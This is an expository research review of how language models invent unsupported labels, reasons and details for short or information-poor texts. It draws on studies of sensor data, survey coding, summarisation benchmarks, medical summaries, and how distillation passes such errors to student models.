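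Under the open prompt, the three datasets had almost the same average at tier 1 (0.164 to 0.170). By tier 3, the average had fallen to 0.125 for GLOBEM and 0.102 for CollegeExperience, but was still 0.168 for StudentLife. Zhu and colleagues think that StudentLife's personal deadlines and classes gave the models material for stories about workload, whereas the other two datasets have only the university's calendar. They argue that the riskiest records have enough detail to make a story plausible but not enough to establish it. The averages fit this argument, though Llama accounts for most of the difference between the datasets.

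A simpler reading is that the longer records added little evidence on the question asked. Screen time and location describe a student's day, but they do not show why the student slept badly. The prompt still called for factors that may have contributed, so a model could only guess or respond that it could not tell. One GLOBEM record lists 25.67 hours of sleep on a day that the researchers' software had flagged for too little sleep. GPT-5-nano offered possible reasons for the poor sleep, but the most likely explanation is an error in the data.

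### What the bounded prompt changed

The bounded prompt lowered the average score by 37% to 42%, depending on the dataset. GPT-5-nano improved most, from about 3.3 faults per explanation to 1.3. Qwen improved by only 6% to 18%. For Llama, the bounded prompt raised the score in three cells of the table where it was already very low, but by no more than a quarter of a fault per explanation.

The rules reduced unsupported causes and diagnoses fairly consistently across models, but reduced overconfidence less evenly. They recommend phrases such as "may suggest", but Zhu and colleagues argue that "may suggest stress" still overreaches if nothing in the record points to stress. Such a hedged suggestion could help a student reflect on their personal data. In the reason field of a dataset, however, it still introduces stress that the record doesn't mention, and a model later trained on the dataset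 may learn to do the same.

These figures come from one automatic judge, Claude. Two co-authors independently scored 100 explanations, but they compared their answers only with each other. Their agreement shows that people can apply the questions with some consistency, but not whether Claude applied them correctly. They agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation overreached at all, and 86.3% of the time on individual questions. Much of the second figure could be due to chance, because Claude answered "yes" to about 12% of the questions overall, and two people answering "yes" at random at that rate would agree 79% of the time.

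The two co-authors' scores for the same explanation differed by 0.091 on average, which is more than the bounded prompt's average effect of 0.05 to 0.07. Random disagreement mostly cancels out over thousands of explanations, but a consistent bias would not. The file that Claude scored also named the prompt and tier behind each explanation, so the scoring was not blind. GPT-5-nano's improvement is probably too large to be an artifact of biased scoring, but Qwen's could be.

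### A partial description against none

The sensor audit has no condition in which the model sees nothing relevant. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) come closer to that. They asked GPT-4, now an old model, to explain moves in a simulated rescue, in which a medic and an engineer search 20 rooms, clear rubble and save victims. In the first condition, GPT-4 saw the current state of the rooms and the move. In the second, it also saw examples of what the same agent did in other situations. The third replaced the full state with a decision path, a list of the facts that a simplified copy of the agent used to arrive at the same move.

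The decision path led to the fewest hallucinations. Surprisingly, the examples of past behavior sometimes led to more hallucinations than no description of behavior at all. After reading the explanations, Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 made fewer assumptions when it had no such description. Its explanations then contained fewer hallucinations but were also less accurate.

They did not measure caution, however, and another of their results fits the idea poorly. Some moves made sense both for an agent that clears rubble or rescues victims on sight and for one that explores every room first. In 20 of these ambiguous cases, ten for the medic and ten for the engineer, the agents were exploring. GPT-4 identified the strategy in none of them, with or without the examples, because it assumed that the agents were out to clear rubble and save victims. With the decision path, it identified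 the strategy in 18. So even without a description, GPT-4 relied on a strong prior about what rescuers do.

The format may also have mattered. The examples were rows of zeros and ones for all 20 rooms, repeated for each situation, and a model could easily confuse one situation with another. The decision path was in plain English. Giving GPT-4 the same examples in words would show whether the problem was partial evidence or hard-to-read evidence.

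If models were generally more cautious when they had less to go on, overreach in the sensor audit should have been lowest at tier 1. For GPT-5-nano it was, in five of the six combinations of dataset and prompt. For Qwen, tier 1 usually had the highest score. Usman's open-weight models also had no replies to read and described the crowd's reaction anyway. Caution in the absence of evidence therefore looks like a habit of some models on some tasks. (Search results that fall short of an answer raise the same problem.)

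### When extra evidence does help

More evidence clearly improves labels when it is relevant to the question. In *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) had models fill gaps in a database of the world's languages, in which 87% of the entries are blank. A typical question is whether a language has implosive consonants (sounds made with an inward flow of air). To check the answers, the researchers hid 1,200 known entries, a third of them from the most poorly documented languages.

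When GPT-5.5 saw only basic facts such as a language's name, family and region, its F1 score was 0.661. Adding other known features of the language raised the score to 0.719, and adding data on geographically nearby languages raised it to 0.900. More evidence did not always help, since also adding data on related languages lowered the score slightly, to 0.885. Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.465 with the basic facts to 0.909 with all of this evidence. Five human annotators who saw the same full prompt reached 0.987 by majority vote, so the evidence was nearly always enough to answer the question, whereas phone records are rarely enough to explain why someone had a bad day.

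The annotators also checked 180 of Llama's rationales, all from the full-evidence condition. They judged an average of 20.9% to contradict the evidence, but agreed only moderately on which ones. The rationale for Northern Amis, a language of Taiwan, assessed the language's "observed anchor features" (known features that tend to occur with the one in question), although the prompt had listed none. The rationale for Anuta cited the related languages that supported the answer but omitted a nearby language that was evidence against it.

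Wang and colleagues examined 60 of these rationales in detail and found no outside facts about the languages. The errors were omissions and misreadings of the prompt. The prompt limited rationales to two sentences and supplied organized evidence to cite, which may have limited invention. The annotators did not check any rationales written from the basic facts alone, so the study cannot show whether Llama invents more when it has less evidence.

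### Right label, invented reason

A researcher can catch an invented label by comparing it with a correct one, but this check won't reveal an invented reason given for a correct label. *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control* (Hsu, Feldhus and Hakimov, 2024) describes an experiment in which four open-weight models labeled texts and explained each label for readers at four levels, from sixth grade to college. OpenChat 3.5 correctly labeled the post "You don't even know what real communism is you nazi" as offensive. But its explanation for high-school readers cited "idiot" and "broken in your head", neither of which is in the post.

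The invented words were also unnecessary, because the post contains a real insult that would have justified the label. OpenChat may have taken them from the example posts in the prompt, since another model's explanation of the same post referred to "the second example". In the same study, Mistral's explanation of a health claim mentioned "gossypiasis", a digestive illness that does not exist. Hsu and colleagues present these as single examples and did not count how often models invented content.

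By a rough count, a majority of annotators in the language study judged 30 of the 180 rationales to be flawed, but the label was still correct in 26 of those 30 cases. A filter that keeps every rationale with a correct label would have kept all 26. Similarly, in the rescue simulation, when the agents followed a fixed route and ignored victims and rubble, GPT-4 with the examples of past behavior predicted the next move correctly 65% of the time but never identified the reason for it. The examples showed that the agents moved north and south, which was enough to predict the move.

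Labels and reasons also fail in different ways. A label comes from a short list, so it can be wrong in only a few ways, and a human coder can supply the right answer. A reason has no single right answer, and each phrase in it is a separate claim about the text, so a single score for the whole sentence would not show which part was invented.

Readers may not notice either. Hsu and colleagues had five people read 200 rationales for hate-speech labels by Mistral and Llama 3. The readers agreed with the model's label 78.3% of the time, although the two models' labels matched the dataset's only about 51% of the time. The rationales may have persuaded the readers, but people often disagree about what counts as hate speech, and no group judged the posts without the rationales. In the rescue study, Zhang and colleagues report that their 29 participants could not detect hallucinations, but their estimate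 is too imprecise to support this. The odds of suspecting a hallucination were 1.6 times as high when there was one, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 10. Participants could therefore have been quite good at detecting hallucinations, or less likely to suspect one when it was there.

### Support by the text and faithfulness to the model

A reason can also misrepresent how the model arrived at its label, which comparing the reason with the text cannot reveal. Researchers call a reason faithful in this sense if it reflects what produced the model's answer. This is different from faithfulness to the source text. The table separates the two properties, using the example post and the Sheryl Crow sentence from Wang and Song's audit.

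| | What produced the label | The stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported and faithful** | The wording of the post | "'Great' followed by 'Again' suggests sarcasm" |
| **Supported, not faithful** | A habit of labeling short posts "negative" | "'Great' followed by 'Again' suggests sarcasm" |
| **Faithful, not supported** | The famous name | "Sheryl Crow is a well-known singer" |
| **Neither** | The famous name | "Sheryl Crow is identified as an entertainer" |

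The last row shows the reason GPT-5.6 Luna actually gave. The label disappeared when Wang and Song masked the name, so the name must have prompted the label. The first two rows have the same reason, so nobody could tell those rows apart by reading the reason.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) applies a similar distinction to models that explain people's choices. It separates predicting a choice correctly, giving a plausible reason for it and identifying what produced it, and argues that evidence for the first two does not establish the third. In experiments that Wang cites, people also gave convincing reasons for choices they had never made, after researchers secretly swapped the outcomes. A reason that is faithful to the model's own process can still be wrong about the person, as when a model really did infer stress from a low step count but the student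 had a cold.

A reviewer can test support by comparing each phrase of the reason with the text, but testing faithfulness requires changing the text and having the model label it again. If a researcher removes "great" and "Again" from the post, leaving only "Well, that went.", and the model still answers "negative", then it did not need those words for the label, even if they appear in its reason. One such result is not conclusive, because the remaining words may also suggest disappointment, but the same result across many posts would point to a pattern.

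Hsu and colleagues' results suggest that a model's labels and reasons may be only loosely connected. Changing the intended reader changed the explanations, but each model's average accuracy on a task moved by at most five percentage points. This is weak evidence, because a model can give the same reason in simpler or more complex words, and individual labels can change while the average stays about the same. Mixtral, for instance, labeled a post supporting Hong Kong's protesters "normal" at three reading levels but "offensive" at the fourth, where it explained that the post's author supported the Chinese Communist Party.

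For a researcher building a dataset, support by the text is more urgent than faithfulness, because anyone who reads the record later, or any model trained on it, has only the post and the reason, not the process that produced the reason. Faithfulness matters more when the researcher wants to fix the labeling model, because a false account of why it chose "entertainment" would lead the researcher to examine the wording of the text when the cause was the name.

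## Observations of real short texts: summaries, classroom speech and survey answers

Most of the experiments so far used texts that researchers wrote or altered so that the answer was missing. Many ordinary short texts do contain the answer, so these experiments don't show whether models invent more when an ordinary text is short. Studies that compare texts of different lengths have had conflicting results.

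### Short passages in FaithBench

The main evidence linking shortness to invention is FaithBench, an October 2024 dataset of 660 human-graded summaries of 66 passages. Ten models wrote the summaries, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, all now old. Annotators graded a hallucination "unwanted" if it contradicted the passage, or if it added something that was neither inferable from the passage nor true. They graded it "benign" if the passage did not support it but common sense or general knowledge did, and "questionable" if readers might disagree about it.

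For most of the ten models, the share of unwanted hallucinations fell as passages grew longer. In short passages, the models often added information. One passage consisted only of the sentence "77,984 cases have been confirmed", and a model described these as cases "of the disease". The passage doesn't mention a disease, although that is probably a good guess.

A one-sentence passage leaves almost nothing to shorten. The passages came from Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, a public ranking of models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a quarter of the leaderboard's passages had about 42 words or fewer, and that the median was 217. The leaderboard also counted any response of five words or fewer as a refusal, so a faithful three-word summary such as "77,984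 cases confirmed" would have counted as one.

How FaithBench chose its passages is a bigger problem for the length result. It picked those whose summaries caused the most disagreement among automatic detectors, programs that judge whether a source supports a piece of output. A faithful summary of a one-sentence passage is easy to verify, so detectors would usually agree on it and the passage would be left out. The short passages that were included may therefore be mostly those where models had added something, while a long passage could be included just because there was more to check. As a result, FaithBench might show more invention in short passages even if models don't generally invent more when summarizing them.

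The same selection affects FaithBench's best-known result, that even the best detectors had a balanced accuracy near 50%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector catches and the share of sound ones that it passes, so guessing gives 50%. The detectors scored this low on summaries that the team had chosen because detectors disagreed about them.

Tamber and colleagues tested detectors again, leaving out the benign and questionable cases. The best result on FaithBench was 68.8%, from OpenAI's o3-mini. With the same prompt, o3-mini reached 82.1% on an older set of summaries that nobody had selected for difficulty in this way. Its score on FaithBench rose to 84.0% when the prompt included nine other summaries of the same passage with human grades. Few annotation projects have nine graded outputs for every text, and even with this help o3-mini missed 74 of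 the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations. (These counts come from a version of the dataset with 75 passages.)

Benign cases matter for labeling too, because a detector that passes true additions would also pass the label "actor" for the text about the choir. With the nine graded examples, o3-mini passed 50 of the 84 benign summaries.

### Longer documents

Vectara introduced a second leaderboard shortly after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and its results show the opposite pattern. It uses 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 words. Across ten groups of articles sorted by length, hallucination rates generally rose as the articles got longer. Rates were also higher for difficult texts, such as an electronics manual, than for simple ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest overall rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5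 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

The new prompt limits a summary to 20% of the original's length and lets the model reply that it cannot summarize the text. The summary of a 42-word passage can therefore have at most eight words, which leaves little room to add a disease. The summary of a long article can be much longer, and a single hallucination is enough to count against the whole summary. Suppose each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported, whatever the length of the article. A summary with three claims would then have about a 3% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, and a summary with 30 would have a 26% chance. The measured hallucination rate would rise steeply with the number of claims, even though the model was no more likely to invent each one.

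The risk per claim may not be constant either. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025), a study of long-document summaries, found that hallucinations concentrate towards the end of long outputs, and more so in longer summaries. This is another reason to attribute part of the trend to output length.

Vectara also scored the summaries with its own commercial detector. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection Commercial vs Open Source* reports that the company's two detectors differ in how well they handle long inputs. Without the commercial detector's error rate at each length, a reader can't tell how much of the rise comes from false alarms rather than hallucinations.

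Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, avoided both problems by filling a database with made-up facts, generating documents from it with templates, and asking 35 open-weight models questions about them. Some questions were about entities that appear nowhere in the documents, or fields that a given document omits. Any specific answer about a nonexistent entity must be invented, so a program can score it without a detector or a judge model.

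At 32,000 tokens, the best model invented answers to 1.19% of these questions. Rates nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, and at 200,000 every model tested was above 10%. But only 11 of the 35 models could be tested at that length, and they did not include GLM 4.5, one of the best at the shorter lengths, so the change of models may explain some of the last increase.

Not every model follows the trend. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), an earlier and smaller study with the same method, found that GLM-4.6 invented answers to 10.2% of the questions that had no answer at 32,000 tokens and 78.6% at 200,000, while Qwen3-Next-80B's rate fell from 40.9% to 15.2%. A model that reads well can still invent answers. At 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 answered 88.3% of the ordinary single-document questions correctly but invented answers to 30.4% of the questions that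 had none.

This is good evidence that very long inputs make many models invent more. We can't infer much about posts from it, since even the shortest input was thousands of times longer than a post like "Well, that went great. Again."

### The one-word utterance

In *Automated Evaluation of Classroom Instructional Support with LLMs and BoWs*, Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch (2023) wanted to give preschool teachers feedback on how well their speech supports learning. They had Llama 2 7B, now a very old model, judge each utterance in a classroom transcript against 11 indicators, such as asking open-ended questions. For each indicator, they asked the model whether "the following sentence" showed it, with the indicator in quotation marks and the teacher's utterance on the next line.

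When the utterance was just "Yes", Llama 2 marked all 11 indicators as present. Asked to explain one of them, "perform self- and parallel talk" (describing aloud what oneself or a child is doing), it treated the indicator's name as the teacher's sentence and described it as a strategy that helps preschoolers develop. Llama 2 had apparently mistaken part of the question for the input, and the actual input, "Yes", for the answer.

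The utterance's shortness probably caused this error. A long paragraph with no sign of any indicator would lack the same information, but a model would be very unlikely to mistake it for a reply to a yes-or-no question. Clearly marking the start and end of the utterance in the prompt might have prevented the error, though the study did not test this. The written explanation was useful in this case because it revealed a mistake that "YES" alone would have hidden.

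The mistake could also affect the scores for whole sessions. The researchers scored each 15-minute session by adding up the model's confidence in each indicator over all utterances, so every stray "Yes" raised all 11 totals.

Other short utterances also got inflated reasons. Llama 2 judged that "Write your own name on", a sentence cut off by the transcription software, helps students make connections because writing their names can give them "a sense of identity and self-awareness". But the big bad wolf's much longer line about blowing the house down also got a false reason, based on two subordinate clauses that the line does not contain.

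The researchers read explanations for 100 utterances and described the kinds of error without counting them, so the study gives no error rate for short or long speech. It does show that the short utterances could be judged. The two researchers' ratings of the 100 utterances correlated at 0.75, while the model's scores correlated at only 0.35 with the average of their ratings.

### Survey answers that give no reason

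Survey answers allow a better comparison, because the same question gets short answers both with and without content. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025) used 5,072 answers from members of a German panel about why they take part. The codebook has 22 categories, such as interest, fun and the incentive (each invitation comes with five euros). "No reason" covers "don't know", blanks and fillers such as "???", and "other" covers meaningful answers that fit nowhere else. Two survey researchers had coded the answers with high agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.91).

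GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral NeMo, all released in 2024, then coded the same answers. The prompt required exactly one category and included the instruction, "Make your best guess, even if it is hard."

GPT-4o made few errors on short answers that gave a clear reason. With only the category names in the prompt, it correctly coded all 376 answers about fun and 1,234 of the 1,252 about interest. The table shows the codes given to the 359 answers that human coders had put under "no reason". The version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 4,048 human-coded answers was tested on only the 72 "no reason" answers in the test set.

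| Model and prompt | "No reason" | "Other" | No usable category | A specific reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, category names only | 134 | 6 | 219 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, one example per category | 50 | 20 | 284 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2, category names only | 47 | 32 | 183 | 97 |
| Llama 3.2, one example per category | 43 | 20 | 134 | 162 |
| Mistral NeMo, category names only | 12 | 2 | 8 | 337 |
| Mistral NeMo, one example per category | 19 | 50 | 37 | 253 |
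| GPT-4o, fine-tuned (72 answers) | 63 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

GPT-4o returned no category for most of these answers. Von der Heyde and colleagues explain that the models often treated such answers as if they contained no response. GPT-4o rarely invented content for them. It gave none of the 359 a specific reason when the prompt had only the category names, and five when the prompt also had examples. The missing categories still distort the data, because "no reason" is a finding about a respondent, and an analyst who drops the uncategorized records will make the panel look more motivated than it is.

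Mistral did invent reasons, putting 298 of the 359 answers under "tell opinion", as if these people had joined the panel to make their views heard. As a result, it assigned 580 answers to that category in total, while the human coders assigned 232. Many of the 359 were presumably identical blanks or fillers, so this may be one mistake repeated many times rather than a measure of how often Mistral invents content in general, but the analyst's totals would be wrong either way.

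Given only the category names, GPT-4o did not invent reasons for people who gave none (the zero in the last column), but it did replace unlisted reasons with listed ones. The human coders had put 255 answers under "other", and GPT-4o gave 246 of them one of the specific reasons on the list. The instruction to guess may have encouraged this, though the team did not test a prompt without it. GPT-4o also put 417 answers under "no reason", but 283 of them belonged elsewhere, and nearly all of those were about the incentive.

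Fine-tuning fixed most of this, including the forced choices, with 34 of the 51 "other" answers in the test set now categorized correctly. This suggests that the models needed to learn how these coders treat uninformative answers, which is not clear from a list of category names. The fine-tuning required thousands of human-coded answers.

### What else changes with length

*Models Ranked for Hallucinations* describes another comparison, in which the company Galileo tested 22 models in 2024 on short, medium and long documents. Most did best on the medium ones. "Short" meant anything under 5,000 tokens, which would include both a post and a ten-page report.

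| Evidence | Lengths compared | Hallucination as length grew | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithBench | From a single sentence upward | Fell for most models | Kind of passage; how it got into the sample |
| Galileo's test | Under 5,000 tokens, medium, long | Lowest at medium length for most models | Where the documents came from |
| Vectara's second leaderboard | Up to 32,000 tokens | Generally rose | Length of the summary; possibly the detector's accuracy |
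| Roig | 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens | Rose for most models | Which models took part |

Models may invent the most content when the text is very short or very long, but these studies can't establish that, because they used different tasks and each changed something besides length.

Genre is the hardest of these factors to separate from length. FaithBench drew on datasets for fact-checking as well as for news summaries. A sentence like "77,984 cases have been confirmed" was probably taken from an article that explained it, and a model may try to supply the missing context. It might not do so for a short text that is complete, such as a weather warning. Topic also varies with length, since a long document is more likely to be a manual or a contract than a remark about someone's day.

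Differences between models can also be larger than any plausible effect of length. Vectara's *Why Does DeepSeek R1 Hallucinate So Much?* reports that DeepSeek R1 hallucinated in 14.3% of summaries and its predecessor V3 in 3.9% on Vectara's original leaderboard, where all models summarized the same passages. The same holds for very short messages. In AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases*, the model behind Apple's notification summaries invented an association in 15% of 900 deliberately ambiguous social scenarios, while Google's much smaller Gemma 3 1B did so in 6%.

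An experiment could separate the effect of length from that of missing information by changing one at a time. For example, models could be asked for the topic of the post "Well, that went great. Again." One variant would add "Third cancelled train this week", which supplies the topic but keeps the post short. Another would add 300 words about how the writer feels, with no hint of the cause, so that the post is long but the topic is still missing. If models named a topic more often for the original post than for this long version, shortness itself would be a cause. Every request would have to ask for one label and one sentence of explanation, so that longer posts did not get longer answers. Zhu and colleagues came closest to this design when they kept the question fixed and lengthened the students' phone records, but their longer records also contained more evidence.

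Without such a test, a minimum word count is a poor safeguard for a labeling project. In the German survey, it would have removed many of the short answers about fun and interest that GPT-4o coded almost perfectly, while keeping any long answer that gave no reason.

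## Training experiments: how invented labels and explanations affect later models

In the German survey, Mistral NeMo invented a motive for most of the respondents who gave none. A smaller model trained on those labels might do the same. This kind of training is called distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's output, such as its labels and rationales.

### From teacher to student

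The problem starts when a teacher model labels a text that doesn't contain the answer. For example, it might give "Well, that went great. Again." the topic "work" and a reason that mentions a meeting. The software saves this record without marking the invented parts. Training then adjusts the student model's parameters to make each saved label and reason more probable given its text. A label that the teacher guessed with 56% confidence counts as much in training as one it gave with near certainty.

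Suppose a teacher model labels the topics of 10,000 posts, 2,000 of which don't indicate a topic. It labels the other 8,000 correctly. Of the 2,000, it answers "cannot determine" for 1,700 and invents a topic for 300, or 15%. The invented labels make up only 3% of the dataset, but they account for every topic it gives for posts that don't indicate one. A reviewer who checks 200 random records should find about six invented labels and may be satisfied with 97% accuracy.

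What the student learns depends partly on which records the engineer keeps.

| Training set | Records | Silent posts | Silent posts with a topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the teacher wrote | 10,000 | 2,000 | 300 (15%) |
| Only records that name a topic | 8,300 | 300 | 300 (100%) |
| Everything, from a form without an escape value | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 (100%) |

The case in the second row could easily happen by accident, because dropping records without a usable label looks like ordinary data cleaning. Dropping them leaves the student model with no examples of abstention.

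If the engineer keeps everything, the result depends on whether the 300 errors follow a pattern, because training moves the student's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data. If the errors are random, the student should learn a probability of about 0.15 for naming a topic on a silent post and 0.85 for "cannot determine". A student that always picks the most likely label would then abstain on all 2,000 posts and invent fewer topics than its teacher. But suppose 350 of the silent posts mention being tired, and the teacher labeled 280 of those "work". The frequency of "work" among the 350 posts is 0.8, so the student would choose it for all of them and exceed its teacher's 300 errors.

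The details that teacher models invent often follow patterns. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in occupations for famous names, and GPT-5.5 labeled customers "frustrated" when a ticket had high priority. Training on reasons adds another problem if the teacher leaves the reason blank whenever it abstains, because the student's only examples of reasons for silent posts are then the 300 with made-up support.

### Doctors' summaries with unsupported details

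The best evidence that student models pick up unsupported content from training data comes from a medical study in which doctors, rather than a teacher model, wrote the training texts. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) used records from a Boston hospital where doctors write each patient a plain-language summary on discharge. They trained models to generate these summaries from the doctors' brief accounts of the hospital stays.

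Two sixth-year medical students marked every detail in 100 of the doctors' summaries that the brief account did not support. They treated that account as the only source of facts about the patient but allowed general advice, such as taking medication as prescribed. They found 286 unsupported or wrong details, including 52 medical conditions, 35 times or dates and 76 descriptive or other words. Only 15 contradicted the account. Most of the rest were probably true, since the doctors had met the patients and could read the full records. Like the label "actor" for the text about the choir, these details came from knowledge outside the source text.

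The team then made a cleaned version of the 100 summaries by removing or replacing each marked detail. They fine-tuned (further trained) one copy of Llama 2 70B on the original summaries and another on the cleaned ones, then had both summarize the same 20 new cases. They used GPT-4 without fine-tuning, with either five examples from one version or no examples in its prompt.

| Model | Examples | Hallucinations per summary | Missing key facts per summary |
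|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4 | 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4 | 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4 | None | 0.45 | 0.82 |

The doctors' summaries had an average of 2.86 marked details each, and the Llama model trained on them produced almost as many. The doctors had a basis for the details they added, but the model could learn only to add details. In one example, it advised a patient to increase a diabetes drug to a dose that was not in the account.

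Cleaning the training examples cut invented conditions from 16 to 7 across the 20 summaries, but unsupported words such as "mild" only fell from 11 to 10. The second result is discouraging because these small embellishments are the closest match to a rationale that calls a mildly negative post "furious". Llama still averaged 1.55 hallucinations per summary after training on examples that had none, so a good part of the problem came from the model itself.

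Twenty cases are very few for an outcome that varies this much. If we treat the two sets of Llama summaries as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7, so the drop of 1.05 could be due to chance. A case-by-case comparison might be more precise. GPT-4's change was six hallucinations in total. The labels are also uncertain, since the two annotators agreed on only about half of the marked details before discussing them.

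An earlier study of the same hospital's records, *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (Adams, Shing and colleagues, 2022), had much more data and found a larger effect. The researchers trained models to write the account of the hospital stay from all the earlier notes. Their automatic test classed 59% of the sentences in the doctors' own accounts as unsupported, because they mentioned a medical term absent from the notes or differed too much from the notes in meaning.

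Removing so much text would have left little to train on, so the team rewrote the unsupported sentences instead. They used one model to corrupt supported sentences with wrong medical terms, and trained a second model to restore them with the notes as a guide. The second model then rewrote the 595,000 unsupported sentences. For example, one sentence described a coughing patient who received two cough medicines. The rewrite kept the cough, dropped the medicines and added a breathing aid that the notes mentioned.

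| Training accounts | Medical terms not in the notes (%) | Supported terms covered (%) | Clinician's rating for consistency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8 | 48.2 | 1.5 |
| Poorly supported accounts removed | 18.4 | 46.9 | 3.2 |
| Unsupported sentences rewritten | 5.6 | 57.1 | 3.5 |

Another version of the rewriting that stayed closer to the wording of the notes reduced the first figure to 3.8%. The automatic scores probably overstate the benefit of rewriting, because the team used similar measures to choose which sentences to rewrite. The clinician's ratings do not have this problem, and in them rewriting has a much smaller advantage over removing bad accounts. However, the ratings cover only ten patients, and the clinician found the rewritten version's summaries less coherent.

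Two milder remedies did little. Training on everything at first and later skipping the examples the model found hardest to predict left the rate at 36.3%, and ignoring only the unsupported terms during training left it at 33.8%. Adams and colleagues suspect that in the first case the model had already learned to hallucinate from the full data and did not unlearn it. If so, it is better to clean a training set before training starts.

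Both studies had far more unsupported content than the 3% in the example above. They show that a student model can learn to add unsupported details when most of its training examples contain them, but they don't show how small that share can be before the effect disappears.

### How many bad rationales a student tolerates

In *MCC-KD*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) varied the proportion of correct solutions in a model's training data. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote step-by-step solutions to arithmetic word problems, and LLaMA-7B learned from two solutions per problem. LLaMA-7B's accuracy on two sets of test problems hardly changed as long as more than 90% of the solutions were correct, but fell markedly when around 80% or fewer were.

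A dataset with 3% invented labels would be safe by that measure, but the measure comes from arithmetic problems that all had answers, not from short texts with missing information. For each kind of problem with wrong solutions, the student would usually also see many correct ones. By contrast, a student trained on the data in the second row of the table above would never see a correct label for a silent post, even though more than 96% of the records would be right.

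"Correct" also meant only that the final answer was right. Chen and colleagues say that good answers usually come with good reasoning. This is plausible for arithmetic but less so for labeling, since most of the flawed rationales in the study of the world's languages came with correct labels.

A student model may not learn to discount bad rationales. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025), the student did about equally well whether it used a rationale as written, judged it first, or judged and corrected it. The paper concludes that the student could hardly distinguish correct rationales from incorrect ones.

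It is also uncertain whether rationales are worth including if the student only has to produce labels. In *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) had 11 teachers explain simulated sensor records from a spacecraft hinge. They gave the teachers the correct diagnosis and told them to justify it without revealing that they had been given it. The best student trained on a mix of rationales and 2,400 labeled records reached an F1 score of 0.780. The same model reached 0.868 when trained on 8,000 labeled records without rationales, though the larger number of labeled records may explain part of the gap.

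Training on rationales without extra label-only records worked poorly. With Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher, the score was 0.375, compared with 0.767 when the training set also had those records, though the amounts of data again differed. A more accurate teacher did not reliably produce a better student. Across nine teachers, the correlation between the teacher's score and the student's was about zero (−0.07). Sensor tables are very different from social media posts, but an engineer who needs only topic labels should at least try training without the reasons. The student then can't learn from the reasons to invent a meeting, although it can still learn from the labels to answer "work".

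### Copying, correcting or exaggerating the teacher

No published experiment appears to test how invented rationales for short texts affect a student model trained on them. The closest is a study of film recommendations, *The Oracle and The Prism* (Zhang, 2025). Its teacher model, FLAN-T5-XXL (11 billion parameters), explained why a film suited someone's viewing history, and a student model, BART-Base (140 million parameters), learned from those explanations. Zhang chose FLAN-T5-XXL partly because it was known to hallucinate.

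Human judges rated the student's explanations as more faithful than the teacher's, and Zhang reports that the student often corrected the teacher's inventions. This is consistent with random errors. If the teacher credits a different wrong director to each film, no single mistake is common enough for the student to learn, so it learns the usual link between the film's genre and the viewer's history. Those histories are also not sparse. They can include up to 50 films, which the student can use to correct an explanation that invents a director. A short text such as "Well, that went great. Again." contains no information about its topic that a student could use in the same way.

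A student model can exaggerate patterns in its teacher's labels. In *Under the Surface*, Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) had language models label texts on which people often disagree, such as possibly offensive posts. The models' labels varied less than people's and favored the majority view. A small classifier trained on such labels favored the majority even more, sometimes leaving out minority views entirely. The teachers in this study were not inventing content, but the shift resembles the one in the example of the tired posts, where a teacher's 80% becomes a student's 100%.

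In the same paper, Das and colleagues found that collections of model-written instructions and answers contained many wrong answers where the model could have admitted that it did not know. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 10,000 examples from such collections or from human-written ones. A manual check of 50 test answers found significantly more hallucinations after training on the model-written examples. Wrong answers may not be the only cause, because the collections also differed in the kinds of task they covered. In a more controlled test, deliberately corrupting half of the answers in one human-written collection made the resulting model perform worse, but the test measured general performance rather than how often the model invented something.

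Saving only the teacher's final choice may be part of the problem. For "Platform 4", a teacher might give "negative" a probability of 0.56, but the dataset records only the label "negative". An engineer with access to the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match them instead, a method known as soft labels. In most comparisons in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025), students trained on soft labels hallucinated less in summaries than students trained on hard labels, which record only the final choice. Soft labels could also help with texts that give no evidence for a label, but only if the teacher is uncertain, because they can't remove a guess that the teacher makes with 99% confidence.

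Teacher models may have become overconfident. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examines student models that got worse at problems they could previously solve. These students often found the right answer in at least one of 16 attempts but no longer gave it in most of them. The paper suggests that rewarding teachers for correct answers trains them to guess, and that distillation passes this habit on to students. This extends the scoring argument of Kalai and colleagues to students, but it remains a hypothesis, and the paper did not test it on texts with missing information.

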